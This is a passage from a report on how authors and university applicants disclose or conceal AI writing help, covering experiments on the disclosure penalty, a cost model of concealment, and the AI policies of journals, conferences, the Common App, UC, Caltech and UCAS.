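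The committee preferred evidence of how students work. Instructors can have students start their writing in class, meet them to discuss progress, or require them to write on a platform that saves every version and to submit that history with the assignment. If a text appeared within a few minutes when comparable work takes hours, the instructor could ask the student to explain. NeurIPS requested the same kind of record, but students would know from the start that they had to keep it. The NeurIPS chairs expect such records to become standard.

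A conversation can show whether the writer understands the text, which a version history cannot. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the editors-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, chose ten submissions heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk about them. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 describes the results in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026). One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy to talk, and another did not appear at the agreed time. Shah held the other seven conversations, and in three of them the authors could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed, what a symbol meant or which part of the text supported a claim in the abstract.

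The journal rejected all ten papers. Shah had picked them from submissions that already looked weak, so three in seven is not an estimate for all submissions. Interviewing authors about 969 papers would be impractical for most conferences, but NeurIPS could have offered a conversation to the 123 authors it asked for drafts, including any who had none.

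## Experiments on how people judge those who disclose AI use

Readers may think less of a paper or its author when the author admits using AI. The resulting loss of trust, or of a favourable decision, is the disclosure penalty. Hiding AI use is also risky, because the author may lose the paper if an editor finds out. Several experiments have measured the disclosure penalty, and their results seem to conflict.

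### Trust in the person

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one, according to the university's account of the work, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms disclosed AI use in their advertisements, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust also fell when a job applicant admitted using AI to write a cover letter.

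Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell even among participants who knew AI well and used it often. Trust fell most when someone else revealed a person's AI use, for example with an AI detector. The figures measure trust, so they don't show how many employers or clients would have turned the person down. The two researchers write in an article for the University of Arizona that this loss of trust may or may not fade as AI becomes more common.

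In a study that Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite, Reif and colleagues found that observers judged employees who got help from AI to be less competent, less motivated and less hireable than those who got help from other people. If readers of applications think the same way, mentioning a chatbot would hurt an applicant more than mentioning a teacher who had given the same advice.

### Ratings of the text

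In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate texts instead of their authors. They took the abstracts of 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT and had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, make two new versions of each, one by editing the human abstract and the other by writing from the full paper.

All 69 readers had some training in computing or statistics, and most had a doctorate or were working towards one. Each rated three abstracts on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers told about half of the readers how each abstract was written and asked the others to guess. The guessers were right 35 times out of 98, about as often as chance would predict, and they recognised only three of the 33 AI-written abstracts.

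| Abstract | Trust, readers guessing | Trust, readers told | Clarity, readers guessing | Clarity, readers told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Human-written, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Readers who knew how each abstract was written trusted AI-edited abstracts most and AI-written ones least. When they saw all three versions of an abstract side by side, 55% preferred the edited one. Readers who had to guess had no significant preference. The informed readers also gave edited abstracts the highest scores for clarity and rated AI-written ones slightly above human-written ones, but the differences in clarity were not statistically significant.

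Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness itself raises trust, even in fully AI-written abstracts. Their figures support this for the other two types of abstract, but trust in the AI-written ones rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. Their main analysis tests whether each average is above zero, which is weaker evidence than comparing the two groups directly.

Disclosure did seem to change what readers looked for. Those who had to guess searched for signs of AI, while those who knew paid more attention to whether the abstract gave results and explained the work. One guesser thought a human-written abstract came from a non-native speaker, then decided from its structure that AI might have written it. A disclosure could protect such a writer from false suspicion if readers believed it.

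Participants in another randomised experiment, *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), rated writing samples for overall quality, organisation and creativity. Disclosing AI help did lower the average rating, and it made readers disagree more about the same text, as Li (2026) reports in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*. Both effects were strongest when AI had generated content rather than made small edits. In a selection process, wider disagreement would make the result for a candidate near the cut-off depend more on which reader gets the file.

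### How both results can be true

The experiments tested different uses of AI. A professor who grades with AI delegates work that students expect the professor to do, whereas an AI-edited abstract still starts from the researcher's own text. Leysen and colleagues cite a study in which the label "AI-generated" counted against news headlines mainly because readers thought AI had done everything. The AI reviewers in their ICLR experiment likewise marked papers down for being entirely AI's work, but not for AI help. The kind of use cannot fully explain the results, since the Arizona participants also penalised people who disclosed using AI only for proofreading.

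The experiments also differed in what they compared disclosure with. In the Arizona experiments, as Ober describes them, trust fell when people learned of AI use they had not known about, so the disclosure may have raised a new doubt. Akpinar and colleagues asked their uninformed readers to guess whether AI was involved, so a text without a disclosure already looked suspicious. Leysen and colleagues compared each disclosure with a statement that the authors had used no AI. If readers come to assume that most writers use AI, the lack of a disclosure will reassure them less, and admitting modest use should reduce trust less than it did in the Arizona experiments.

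Participants were also judging different things. Akpinar and colleagues cite an experiment by Rae in which labelling a text as AI-assisted did not change how much readers trusted its quality, but did make its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. Judgements of the creator matter more in admissions than they do for a research abstract.

### Peer reviewers, recruiters and admissions officers

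Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human peer reviewer's rating. The closest studies are about AI text rather than disclosure. In one, decisions to accept scientific abstracts did not depend on whether AI had generated them. In another, which used real peer reviews, human reviewers gave lower scores to weak papers in which software had detected AI text than to other weak papers, but strong papers with detected AI text did not get lower scores.

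The best evidence on recruitment comes from the cover-letter experiment and Reif and colleagues' finding on hireability. None of the published accounts of these experiments mentions university admissions officers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel studied real master's applications, but they looked at essays that software had labelled as AI-written, not at applicants who had disclosed AI use. The size of the disclosure penalty in admissions is therefore unknown.

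### Why writers stay silent

Commentators often blame the low disclosure rates in journals on stigma, as Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) did when it reported He and Bu's count. Researchers themselves tend to give other reasons. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* includes a survey in which 75 of 110 researchers who had used AI said that they had not disclosed it. They could choose several reasons:

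- 60% said that the use was too minor to be worth disclosing
- 56% did not think that disclosure was necessary
- 19% were unsure how or where to disclose
- 17% said that the journal, conference or funder did not require it
- 16% worried about how others would see it

People may prefer to call a use minor than to admit that they were afraid, so the 16% figure could be too low. But a larger survey of 777 researchers, by Yusuf and colleagues (2025), has a similar result. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's summary, researchers probably don't disclose AI use because they decide for themselves that it was appropriate and because they have come to see it as normal. Some researchers accept concealment more openly. In a 2025 *Nature* survey that Li cites, 17% of mid-career researchers had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% would have been willing to.

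Writers also see less need for disclosure than readers do. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 adults in the United States a short description of a text written with AI, which put them in the position of either the reader or the writer. None of the texts was subject to a ban on AI. Participants then said whether disclosure was necessary.

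When the writer had let AI take the lead, participants in the writer's position had about 80% lower odds of saying its use should be disclosed than those in the reader's position. Readers also wanted disclosure most in these cases. The estimated gap almost disappeared when the writer had steered the AI closely. The writer's effort made no significant difference to either side's answers. The purpose of the text made no significant difference either, even between a school application or cover letter and a blog post.

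*Secret Use of Large Language Models (2024)*, which includes an experiment with 300 users, distinguishes people who hide AI use from people who don't mention it but would answer honestly if asked. The second group would presumably disclose their use to a journal that asks every author. Students are the group closest to applicants, and some hide their AI use. Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues (2025) describe how college students conceal it and how they justify doing so.

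Clearer forms could help writers who don't know what to report, though they can do little for writers who expect disclosure to count against them. Ahmetoglu and colleagues gave 31 academic authors an online form that builds a disclosure statement from their answers. The statements were longer and more complete than those the authors wrote unaided, and the authors were no less comfortable with them.

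### When a self-interested writer discloses

*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) lists considerations that may affect the choice, including how easily readers could detect the AI use, what penalty the rules set for hiding it, and what harm the writer expects from admitting it. The paper draws the list from earlier research and reports no new data, but these three considerations are enough for a simple model.

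Let *D* be the disclosure penalty, *p* the chance of being caught after staying silent, and *L* the loss if caught. A writer who discloses loses *D* for certain. A writer who stays silent loses *L* with probability *p*, which is an average loss of *p* × *L*. A writer who cares only about the outcome therefore discloses if

*D* < *p* × *L*

Dividing both sides by *L* shows that the two choices are equal when the chance of being caught is *D*/*L*. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when they are exposed than when they confess, so *L* is larger than *D*. But even if exposure loses them ten times as much trust as confession, silence is still the better choice whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%.

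The numbers in the next two examples are invented for illustration. Suppose an author had a chatbot redraft part of a journal article. Acceptance is worth 100 points to the author, and disclosure would reduce the chance of acceptance from 30% to 28%, so *D* is 2 points. Being caught could bring a retraction and an investigation by the author's university, which the author counts as a loss of 500 points. If the chance of being caught is 1%, the average loss from staying silent is 5 points, and the author should disclose. If the chance is 0.2%, the average loss is only 1 point. The break-even chance is 2/500, or 0.4%.

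Suppose an applicant had a chatbot draft a personal statement for a university that allows this if applicants disclose it, and that a place is worth 100 points. The university wants to learn about the applicant from the essay, so suppose also that disclosure would cut the chance of admission from 20% to 12%, which makes *D* 8 points. An applicant caught before the decision loses a 20% chance of a place, so *L* is 20 points. Even with a 10% chance of being caught, an applicant who stays silent loses only 2 points on average. Disclosing is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is above 40%.

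An applicant would lose more if the university withdrew the place after they had turned down other offers, or if universities told each other whom they had caught. Still, an author usually has a reputation and a career at stake, while a rejected applicant can often apply elsewhere without the other university finding out.

The model leaves out most people's dislike of telling a direct lie. If *h* is how much the writer dislikes lying, the condition becomes *D* < *p* × *L* + *h*. A compulsory question or a signed attestation probably raises *h*, which may be one reason disclosure is more common at conferences and journals that ask every author.

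Mohapatra and Pruthi note that disclosure can also help authors, because it can serve as evidence of how much AI they used if a detector wrongly suggests that they broke the rules. The NeurIPS position paper track set a lower detector threshold for authors who had declared no AI use, which raised *p* for those who were hiding it.

An institution can make honesty the better choice by increasing the chance of catching people who hide AI use, punishing them more harshly, or reducing the penalty for disclosure. Harsher punishment is the easiest to announce, but it also falls on people whom a detector wrongly accuses. The disclosure penalty may depend on what other people do. Leysen and colleagues point out that if a conference accepts a fixed share of papers, and every paper loses the same number of points for a disclosure, the ranking does not change. If only a few authors disclose, they bear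 the full penalty.

### Why silence does not give users away

If non-users could prove that they had not used AI, silence would soon become suspicious. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants used AI. The other 40 would prove that they hadn't, and readers could conclude that the 60 had. Light users would then want to prove that they had used it only lightly, and so on until only the heaviest users stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. It explains why buyers are suspicious of a seller who won't show a car's inspection report.

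Disclosure of AI use does not unravel in this way, because a user can write "I did not use AI" as easily as a non-user can. Suppose that five of the 60 users disclose. Of the other 95 applicants, 55 (58%) used AI. A reader who knew these totals would be certain about the five, but would put the chance that any one of the others had used AI at 58%, down from 60% before anyone disclosed. The five disclosures would do almost nothing to expose the other users. Saved drafts could make non-use easier to demonstrate, but an applicant could produce similar drafts by copying out a chatbot's text by hand and revising it along the way.

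### Protection for those who disclose

Li, a researcher at Lancaster University, argues that publishers' disclosure policies are incomplete. His preprint examines 15 public documents from ten organisations, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, COPE, ICLR and NeurIPS. Nine of the organisations require authors to disclose AI use, and the tenth, a conference on AI and ethics, bans AI-generated text. None of the ten tells reviewers how to weigh a disclosure or offers a way to complain that a disclosure led to an unfair decision.

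Only Wiley promises authors any protection. Its guidelines say that "AI use in manuscript development is not grounds for rejection" and that editors should judge the research "regardless of the technologies used". Li notes that this promise appears in the guidance for authors but not for reviewers, who could therefore miss it. According to Li, Wiley also has authors put the disclosure in the cover letter, which only editors see. This may protect authors from reviewers' prejudice better than the promise does, but it also keeps the information from readers.

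Li proposes four safeguards:

- Reviewer guidelines should state that disclosed AI use in preparing a manuscript is not a reason to reject it or lower its score.
- They should tell reviewers to treat a disclosure as a sign of openness, not as evidence about the quality of the research.
- They should cover every level of AI use, from light editing to generating content, and allow a lower score only for a specific problem with the work itself.
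- Authors should be able to complain if they think that a disclosure influenced the decision.

Li examined only public documents, so some publishers may already instruct reviewers privately. His proposals would reduce *D* if reviewers followed them, but a reviewer who dislikes AI could give a lower score for "originality" without mentioning the disclosure. The author would struggle to prove this, because nobody would have reviewed the same paper without the statement. To test whether its reviewers penalise disclosure, a journal could withhold the statement from a random half of them until they had submitted their scores.

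A university would find it harder to make Wiley's promise, because an admissions officer can't easily ignore how an essay was written and still use it to judge the writer.

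## American college essays: the Common Application, the University of California and Caltech

American colleges rarely ask applicants to describe how they used AI. Most have applicants sign a statement that the application is their own work, and some also limit AI use. GradPilot's *Only 16 Schools Ask About AI Use* (2026) covers 174 American universities and lists only two that ask applicants whether AI helped them. GradPilot sells AI detection and essay scoring to applicants. By comparison, He and Bu found that about 70% of leading journals required authors to disclose AI use.

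The Common Application, the University of California (UC) and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) all limit applicants' use of AI, but none requires them to disclose it.

| | Common Application | University of California | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|
| What applicants must do | Sign that everything is their own work | Sign a Statement of Application Integrity | Review the AI guidelines before submitting essays |
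| What the rule says about AI | Presenting its "substantive" output as one's own is fraud | It may help with readability | It may check grammar, prompt ideas and help with research on applying |
| Must applicants describe their AI use? | No | No | No |
| Who checks | The colleges | The university, with plagiarism software | No method stated |
| Possible consequence | Withdrawn offer, expulsion or loss of a degree | Disqualification | Withdrawn offer |

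### The Common Application's fraud clause

The Common Application (Common App) is an online application form that more than 1,000 colleges accept. Many colleges add their own essay questions, known as supplements. Before submitting, applicants certify that the whole application is "my own work, factually true, and honestly presented". The Common App sends each college the applicant's signature and the date of signing.

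The Common Application's certification does not mention AI. A separate fraud policy has covered AI since August 2023, according to GradPilot's *Common App AI Policy Decoded*. Brown University's *Integrity in the Application Process* reproduces the policy's wording, under which fraud includes "intentionally misrepresenting as one's own original work" another person's ideas, language or experiences, or "the substantive content or output of an artificial intelligence platform, technology, or algorithm".

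The clause does not define "substantive", which is about as vague as the "substantial" use that many journals ask authors to disclose. Under GradPilot's strict reading, a sentence rewritten by a chatbot would count, and perhaps even a topic suggested by one. Not all colleges that adopt the clause read it this way. Brown says that applicants may not use AI for application content "under any circumstances", but then allows it for spelling and grammar. Notre Dame also accepts AI for brainstorming. Penn Admissions' *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process* lets applicants to the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) use AI to organise their thoughts. A student who asks a chatbot which of three childhood memories would make the best essay is probably within the rules at Notre Dame and Penn, but not at Brown.

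Because the clause is about misrepresentation, an applicant who disclosed that a chatbot had drafted the essay might not be committing fraud, but could not truthfully certify that the essay was their own work. Disclosing AI help makes it acceptable in most journals, whereas on the Common App it would only show that the applicant had signed a false certification.

The Common App does not run AI detectors, according to GradPilot, so enforcement starts when a reader at a college suspects an applicant and reports them. PrepScholar, a test-preparation company, says the Common App then investigates and may contact the applicant's other colleges. GradPilot says the Common App can also mark the applicant's account and notify every college on their list.

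An applicant caught by one college could therefore lose places at several. Sharing findings between colleges makes concealment riskier, but it could also spread a mistaken accusation. Penalties can also come years later, because the certification allows a college to expel a student or revoke a degree. Notre Dame warns that submitting AI-drafted text may lead to a withdrawn offer or expulsion.

### The University of California's line between advice and text

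UC has its own application, in which applicants answer "personal insight questions" in no more than 350 words each and sign the Statement of Application Integrity. As quoted in GradPilot's *UC Santa Barbara AI Policy for College Applications*, the statement lets them take advice on content and editing, including from generative AI on how to make an answer easier to read. What they submit, in both substance and wording, has to be their own.

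If a chatbot tells an applicant that her second paragraph is hard to follow and she rewrites it herself, the chatbot has clearly given advice. If it returns a smoother paragraph and she pastes that in, she has used AI for readability, but the final text is no longer hers. Chatbots usually offer new wording when asked for clearer prose, so the applicant has to treat it as a suggestion and write her own version. Nobody reading the finished answer could tell whether she had written her own version or pasted in the chatbot's.

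In 2023 notes for school counsellors, the University of California (UC) said that AI could be useful for planning and drafting answers, and might help students who could not afford paid consultants. Its main worry was that AI could not supply a student's own voice and experiences. UC also warned that it might flag an unedited AI answer as plagiarism.

Thacker (2026), in *The 8 Most Detailed AI Policies in U.S. Admissions*, written for GradPilot, quotes UC's later statements that it runs the answers through plagiarism software and may disqualify applicants who submit AI-generated answers. Plagiarism software could catch two applicants who submitted the same answer, but it would usually miss a new answer written by a chatbot. GradPilot's page on UC Santa Barbara says the campus also uses AI detection tools, but the UC statements that Thacker quotes mention only plagiarism checks.

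UC can also ask applicants to show that the writing is theirs, according to GradPilot's *University of California, Riverside AI Policy for College Applications*. Applicants who had saved their drafts would find this easier. UC Santa Cruz gives graduate applicants 14 days to appeal if it cancels their admission for falsified information.

Individual programs within UC can set stricter rules. UC Davis' business school, in its *Statement of Application Integrity*, allows applicants to use AI to improve clarity, grammar and readability, but requires the ideas, content and final text to be their own. GradPilot's *University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) AI Policy for College Applications* reports that UCLA's law school prohibits AI altogether.

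### Caltech's examples

Caltech uses a single policy for undergraduate and graduate applicants. Caltech's *Undergraduate and Graduate Admissions AI Policy* replaces words such as "substantive" with examples.

| Caltech considers this ethical | Caltech considers this unethical |
|---|---|
| Checking the grammar and spelling of a finished essay, for example with Grammarly | Copying and pasting from an AI generator |
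| Generating questions or exercises to start brainstorming | Relying on AI content to outline or draft an essay |
| Researching the application process | Replacing the applicant's own voice and tone with AI content |
| | Translating an essay written in another language |

For cases not on the list, Caltech suggests that applicants ask whether a trusted adult could ethically do the same task. A teacher could correct the spelling in an essay but not write a draft for the student to adjust. The comparison works better for drafting than for planning. Many people would accept a teacher suggesting that a student move the last paragraph to the start, but a student who got the same advice from a chatbot might be relying on AI for an outline.

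The ban on translation is stricter than the rules at Elsevier and ICLR, which let authors translate their papers with AI as long as they disclose it. A paper can report the same results after translation, but a translated essay contains the translator's choice of words, and Caltech says it reads essays to hear the applicant's voice. The ban puts applicants who think and write best in another language at a disadvantage.

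Caltech told applicants for autumn 2025 that they "will be asked to review" the guidelines. Applicants for autumn 2026 "must" review them, and Caltech may withdraw an offer from anyone who fails to comply. The guidelines contain no question about AI use and do not explain how Caltech would discover a violation. Help with an outline would be especially hard to discover, because an applicant could follow a chatbot's plan without using any of its sentences.

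### Colleges without a policy

Most colleges have no AI rule as specific as these. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, has surveyed admissions officers several times. Its September 2025 survey covered 220 officers, according to GradPilot's *Most Colleges Have No AI Policy for Admissions*.

| Kaplan survey | No policy or rules | AI writing banned | AI writing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges, published January 2024 | 85% | Not separately reported | Not separately reported |
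| Colleges, 2024 | 72% | 25% | 2% |
| Colleges, September 2025 | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Law schools, 2024 | 54% | 45% | 1% |

The increase in bans that Kaplan (2025) reported, from 25% to 30% of colleges, could easily be due to chance with about 200 respondents a year. The fall from 85% without rules to 68% without a policy is too large to be chance alone, although a change in the question may explain part of it. The samples are also small compared with the whole sector. College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, sent a survey to about 2,800 institutions in 2025 for its *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*.

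A college without an AI policy does not necessarily accept AI essays. If it uses the Common App, the certification and fraud clause still apply. One admissions officer told Kaplan that the office felt it was "a 'given'" that students knew the essay should be their own. But Amit Schlesinger, a director at Kaplan, said in ABA Journal that applicants may take the lack of a policy as permission. Both readings are plausible, so an honest applicant can be unsure whether a chatbot's suggestions are allowed.

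Applicants seem to want clearer rules more than looser ones. Kaplan (2025) surveyed students preparing for law school and found that 83% wanted law schools to have official policies on AI in admissions essays, while only 27% thought schools should allow AI to help with the essays.

Thacker counted the words that each of 174 universities had published about AI in admissions, and the median was 32. Policies can differ within a single university. Georgetown banned its undergraduate applicants from using AI for any part of the application, while one of its business programs accepted help with structuring and refining an essay. Georgetown's undergraduate college joined the Common App in autumn 2026 (Carroll 2026, *A first look at Georgetown’s application for its inaugural year*), so its applicants now sign the general certification too.

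### Pledges and real disclosure questions

GradPilot counted 158 universities that asked nothing about AI, 14 that required an attestation, one that made disclosure optional and one that required it. Fifteen universities therefore had some requirement, but signing an attestation is different from disclosing AI use.

The pledges themselves vary, according to GradPilot and Thacker:

- Graduate applicants to Southern Methodist University (SMU) confirm that they completed the application without any AI assistance.
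- Applicants to North Carolina State University (NC State) sign that no other person or generative AI system created their materials.
- Applicants to the University of Virginia pledge that their materials are original and "not primarily a product of AI".

A student who used AI only to find spelling mistakes could sign the NC State and Virginia pledges but not SMU's. A student who had a chatbot rewrite a quarter of the sentences might honestly sign Virginia's pledge while breaking the university's separate instruction not to paste text from an AI tool. GradPilot's *AI Attestation in College Applications* notes that NC State also allows applicants to brainstorm with AI, which its pledge does not mention.

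GradPilot's count is less reliable than its exact figures suggest. It lists Brown and Caltech among the 14 universities with an AI attestation, but neither describes a separate signed statement about AI for undergraduates. Brown reproduces the Common App's general certification and then states its own rule, while Caltech has applicants review its guidelines. If the general certification counted, hundreds of colleges would belong on the list.

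GradPilot's pages also contradict each other. One lists Harvard as having a ban and an attestation, while another lists it as having no AI policy. The second page also describes disclosure of AI help as optional at Stanford, although the count gives Carleton College as the only institution with optional disclosure. The true number of institutions with a disclosure question could be several times higher than two, and their share would still be far below that of journals.

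Carleton includes a checkbox for AI in a list of resources that applicants may have used, such as tutors, counsellors and test preparation. GradPilot found no penalty attached to it. Applicants can disclose AI use without it being singled out as shameful, and the college learns how common it is among its applicants. However, a ticked box doesn't show whether the chatbot corrected a comma or suggested the whole story.

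Swarthmore College requires applicants who used AI to acknowledge it, much as they would credit a human editor. This is closer to a journal's disclosure rule. But GradPilot also lists Swarthmore among colleges that allow AI only for brainstorming. If so, an applicant who had a chatbot draft a paragraph could follow the disclosure rule only by admitting to breaking the other. People who write opinion pieces for JAMA Network journals are in the same position. Under such rules, people will mostly disclose harmless uses.

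Georgetown's law school uses the idea of disclosure without asking for a statement. In a passage that Thacker quotes, it tells applicants to change their approach if they would want to leave out or play down what an AI tool had done. The test requires no work from the school and makes applicants think about the reader before submitting. It works only for applicants who already want to be honest, because nobody sees the answer.

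GradPilot advises applicants that volunteering a minor use of AI is unlikely to help them at colleges that do not ask about it. This is commercial advice, but it agrees with the experiments on the disclosure penalty.

### What applicants use AI for

*Generative AI in Prehealth Applications* (Chuck, 2026) reports on a survey of applicants to training programs in medicine and other health professions, who used AI to get feedback on essays, prepare for interviews and research schools. Only the feedback could change an essay's wording, so a rule requiring applicants to disclose AI use only in the text they submit would not cover the other two uses.

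Isley, Gaebler and Goel found that essays largely written by AI were widespread at one master's program and counted against the applicants. Their study can't show how many high school students applying to college use AI, or how many ask a chatbot for comments and then rewrite their essays themselves.

Anderson (2026) describes the problem from the applicants' side in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*. Anderson teaches writing to low-income students who would be the first in their families to attend college. They want to learn what AI prose sounds like so that they can avoid it, because their own sentences might otherwise make a college suspicious and they don't know how colleges check. If a student who wrote every word removes a good phrase for this reason, the essay becomes less personal.

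The rules can also put applicants who don't use AI at a disadvantage. Boston University lets applicants use AI to support their own ideas, so an applicant there who avoids it may be competing against people with more help. Anderson asks readers to imagine a student applying to five colleges with five different policies, from a school where nobody teaches the ethical use of AI. She cites a College Board study of more than 10,000 students, parents and teachers. It found that private schools were more than twice as likely as public ones to permit generative AI, and also more than twice as likely to have policies on it. A long disclosure form would probably be easier for applicants from those private schools, because they have had more practice describing how they use AI.

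### What colleges do instead of asking

A college can give the essay less weight. Duke University no longer gives essays a numerical score because of concerns about AI, according to GradPilot, which attributes the statement to Duke's dean, Guttentag. This removes the direct reward for polished prose, including for applicants who write unusually well without help. The essay can still influence decisions, since a reader may remember one applicant's story and forget another's.

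Penn introduced its approach in August, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Admissions releases AI guidelines for undergraduate application cycle* (2026). Penn tells applicants that an essay is not ready if they could not explain in a conversation how they arrived at it. It applies the same test to help from a chatbot, a counsellor or a thesaurus, which is whether the applicant is producing the content.

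Nihar Shah applied much the same test when he spoke with authors whose journal submissions looked suspicious. Penn, however, suggests that applicants apply it to themselves, and does not promise to interview everyone. A ten-minute conversation with each of 50,000 applicants would take more than 8,000 hours. Limiting the conversations to 5,000 finalists would cut this to about 830 hours, which a large admissions office could manage.

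Interviews have weaknesses too. An applicant can rehearse a story that a chatbot invented, or keep a chatbot open on screen during a video interview. UC Davis forbids business school applicants from using chatbots or transcription software during the interview, and may follow up if it has doubts.

Brown already uses spot checks for facts other than authorship. Each year it draws a random sample of admitted students who have decided to enrol and asks their school counsellors to confirm a few details from their applications. Brown sends the requests in May, and answers are due by 1 July. It tells students in the sample that it has no particular suspicion of them.

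A college could adapt this by asking a random sample of students to discuss their essays or show drafts. Random selection would keep the checks from falling mainly on students with an unusual style. But a small sample gives a selfish applicant little reason to disclose AI use. In the earlier invented example, the applicant lost 8 points on average by disclosing and 20 by being caught. With a 5% chance of being checked, an applicant who didn't disclose would lose at most 1 point on average.

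Short answers also make detection software less useful. Notre Dame's supplement has one answer of up to 150 words and two of 50 to 100 words. All three are shorter than Pangram recommends for its detector, so checking each answer separately would give weak evidence. Some colleges now ask applicants about AI, but as an essay subject. Anderson cites a prompt in Villanova University's supplement and worries that it favours students whose schools taught them about the technology.

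### Calls to reveal how colleges check

In October 2026, Anderson called on admissions offices to be open about their policies and procedures for detecting AI. An applicant may know the penalty for submitting an AI-written essay but not whether a college uses a detector, or what evidence it would accept from someone wrongly accused.

Publishing the procedure would help honest applicants most. They could save their drafts if they knew a college accepted them as evidence, and counsellors could help them respond to an accusation. Applicants can already buy a check of their essays from companies such as GradPilot, which weakens the usual argument that openness would teach cheats how to pass. A college could still keep its exact threshold private while naming its software, stating whether a person reviews every flag and explaining how to appeal.

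On 7 September 2026 Tim Walberg, chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, sent three questions about colleges and AI to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and spending for Congress. He noted that the Common App had handled 9.4 million first-year applications in the 2025–26 season, 5% more than the year before. Two of the questions are about colleges' own use of AI, for instance to read essays or choose scholarship winners. The third is about how selected colleges identify and address applicants' AI use, and how effective they have found their efforts.

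## British applications: the UCAS personal statement and Cardiff University's policy

Undergraduate applicants in Britain write a single personal statement that goes to every university they choose, whereas American colleges often add their own essay questions to the shared application form. British applicants apply through the Universities and Colleges Admissions Service (UCAS), a charity that handles applications from around 700,000 people a year to more than 380 universities and colleges. They can apply for up to five courses at once, according to UCAS's *New personal statement to help level the playing field for disadvantaged students* (2024). UCAS has its own rule on AI, but leaves each university to decide what to do about applicants who may have broken it.

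### What UCAS allows and what applicants declare

UCAS's *A guide to using AI and ChatGPT with your personal statement* says applicants may use a chatbot to suggest topics or a structure and to check a draft for readability, which can include rephrasing sentences to make them shorter. A university could consider it cheating if an applicant generates all or much of the statement with a chatbot and presents it as their own words. UCAS may also flag anything not in the applicant's own words as fraud.

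Before submitting, applicants tick a box to accept a declaration. In it, UCAS says the personal statement "must be completed by you" and lists friends, writing services and AI software as outside sources. If UCAS reasonably considers that one of these may have supplied material, it may notify the applicant's school and chosen universities.

The UCAS declaration is an attestation, like the Common App's certification, but it names AI directly. Applicants who asked a chatbot about structure tick the same box as those who have never used one, so universities can't tell from the declaration who used AI in the ways UCAS permits.

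The limits of those uses are not always clear. UCAS suggests trying Microsoft Copilot, which can turn a few bullet points into the first draft of a paragraph, but tells applicants not to paste AI text into the final version. If an applicant changes only a few words of such a paragraph, AI has probably still "provided" it. Like UC's applicants, UCAS applicants have to judge how much rewriting is enough.

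Accounts of the UCAS rule differ. Suslova writes in *Artificial Intelligence is changing university admissions* that UCAS applicants must confirm they haven't used AI for any part of their application. Anyone who believed this would avoid help that UCAS itself recommends. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, reported in its 2024 blog post *Can I use AI in my personal statement?* that teachers and advisers who let students use AI in "more significant ways" seemed to be following the guidance most closely.

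### How UCAS checks for copying

UCAS compares every undergraduate statement with earlier statements and with samples from websites, then adds it to its collection. UCAS's *Similarity Guidance for Applicants* explains that the software ignores common words, which make up about half of a typical 600-word statement, and looks for matching sentences. Two people writing independently will very rarely produce several identical sentences, so several matches are strong evidence of copying.

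UCAS staff review any statement that shows more than 30% similarity and decide whether to send a report to the applicant and the chosen universities. If every sentence counted equally, eight matches in a 25-sentence statement would be enough to trigger a review. According to Loughborough University's *Procedure for UCAS applications flagged by the Similarity Detection Service*, universities receive the percentage of similar sentences and information about their source. The applicant can see a colour-coded transcript of the matches, which is much easier to answer than a score from an AI detector.

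A report can still mislead. If a friend copies an applicant's draft and applies first, UCAS flags the original writer's statement. UCAS does not expect any grounds for appeal against a report, so the writer would have to explain the matches to the universities. According to UCAS's *What is a similarity report?*, the universities may contact applicants to discuss a report, but they don't have to.

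Like UC's plagiarism software, the check will usually miss chatbot-written text. UCAS argues that AI-written statements will become easier to match because chatbots learn from the statements people write with them. The software may catch some stock phrases, but a chatbot would have to repeat much of another statement to reach 30%.

Study International's *British Council* quotes a British Council official in Malaysia who said UCAS had told her it has "rigorous processes" to detect statements generated entirely by AI. UCAS's published guidance describes only the similarity check in any detail. Applicants therefore can't tell whether UCAS also uses an AI detector, or how they could respond to its result.

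### Three questions instead of one essay

Applicants for courses starting in 2026 were the first to answer three questions instead of writing one continuous text. The questions ask why they want to study the subject, how their qualifications and studies have prepared them for it, and what else they have done to prepare outside education. Each answer must have at least 350 characters, and the total limit is still 4,000, according to UCAS's *Reforming admissions*.

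UCAS did not give AI as a reason for the change. It cited research in which 83% of applicants found the process stressful and 79% found the statement difficult to write without support. It announced the questions alongside figures showing that 25.4% of young people from the most disadvantaged backgrounds in England had applied, compared with 60.7% from the most advantaged. BBC News' *Ucas to reform university personal statements* also gave disadvantage as the reason. The only possible hint about AI in the announcement is a remark by Lee Elliot Major, a professor of social mobility, that more structure would "deter fabrication", which could equally refer to invented work experience.

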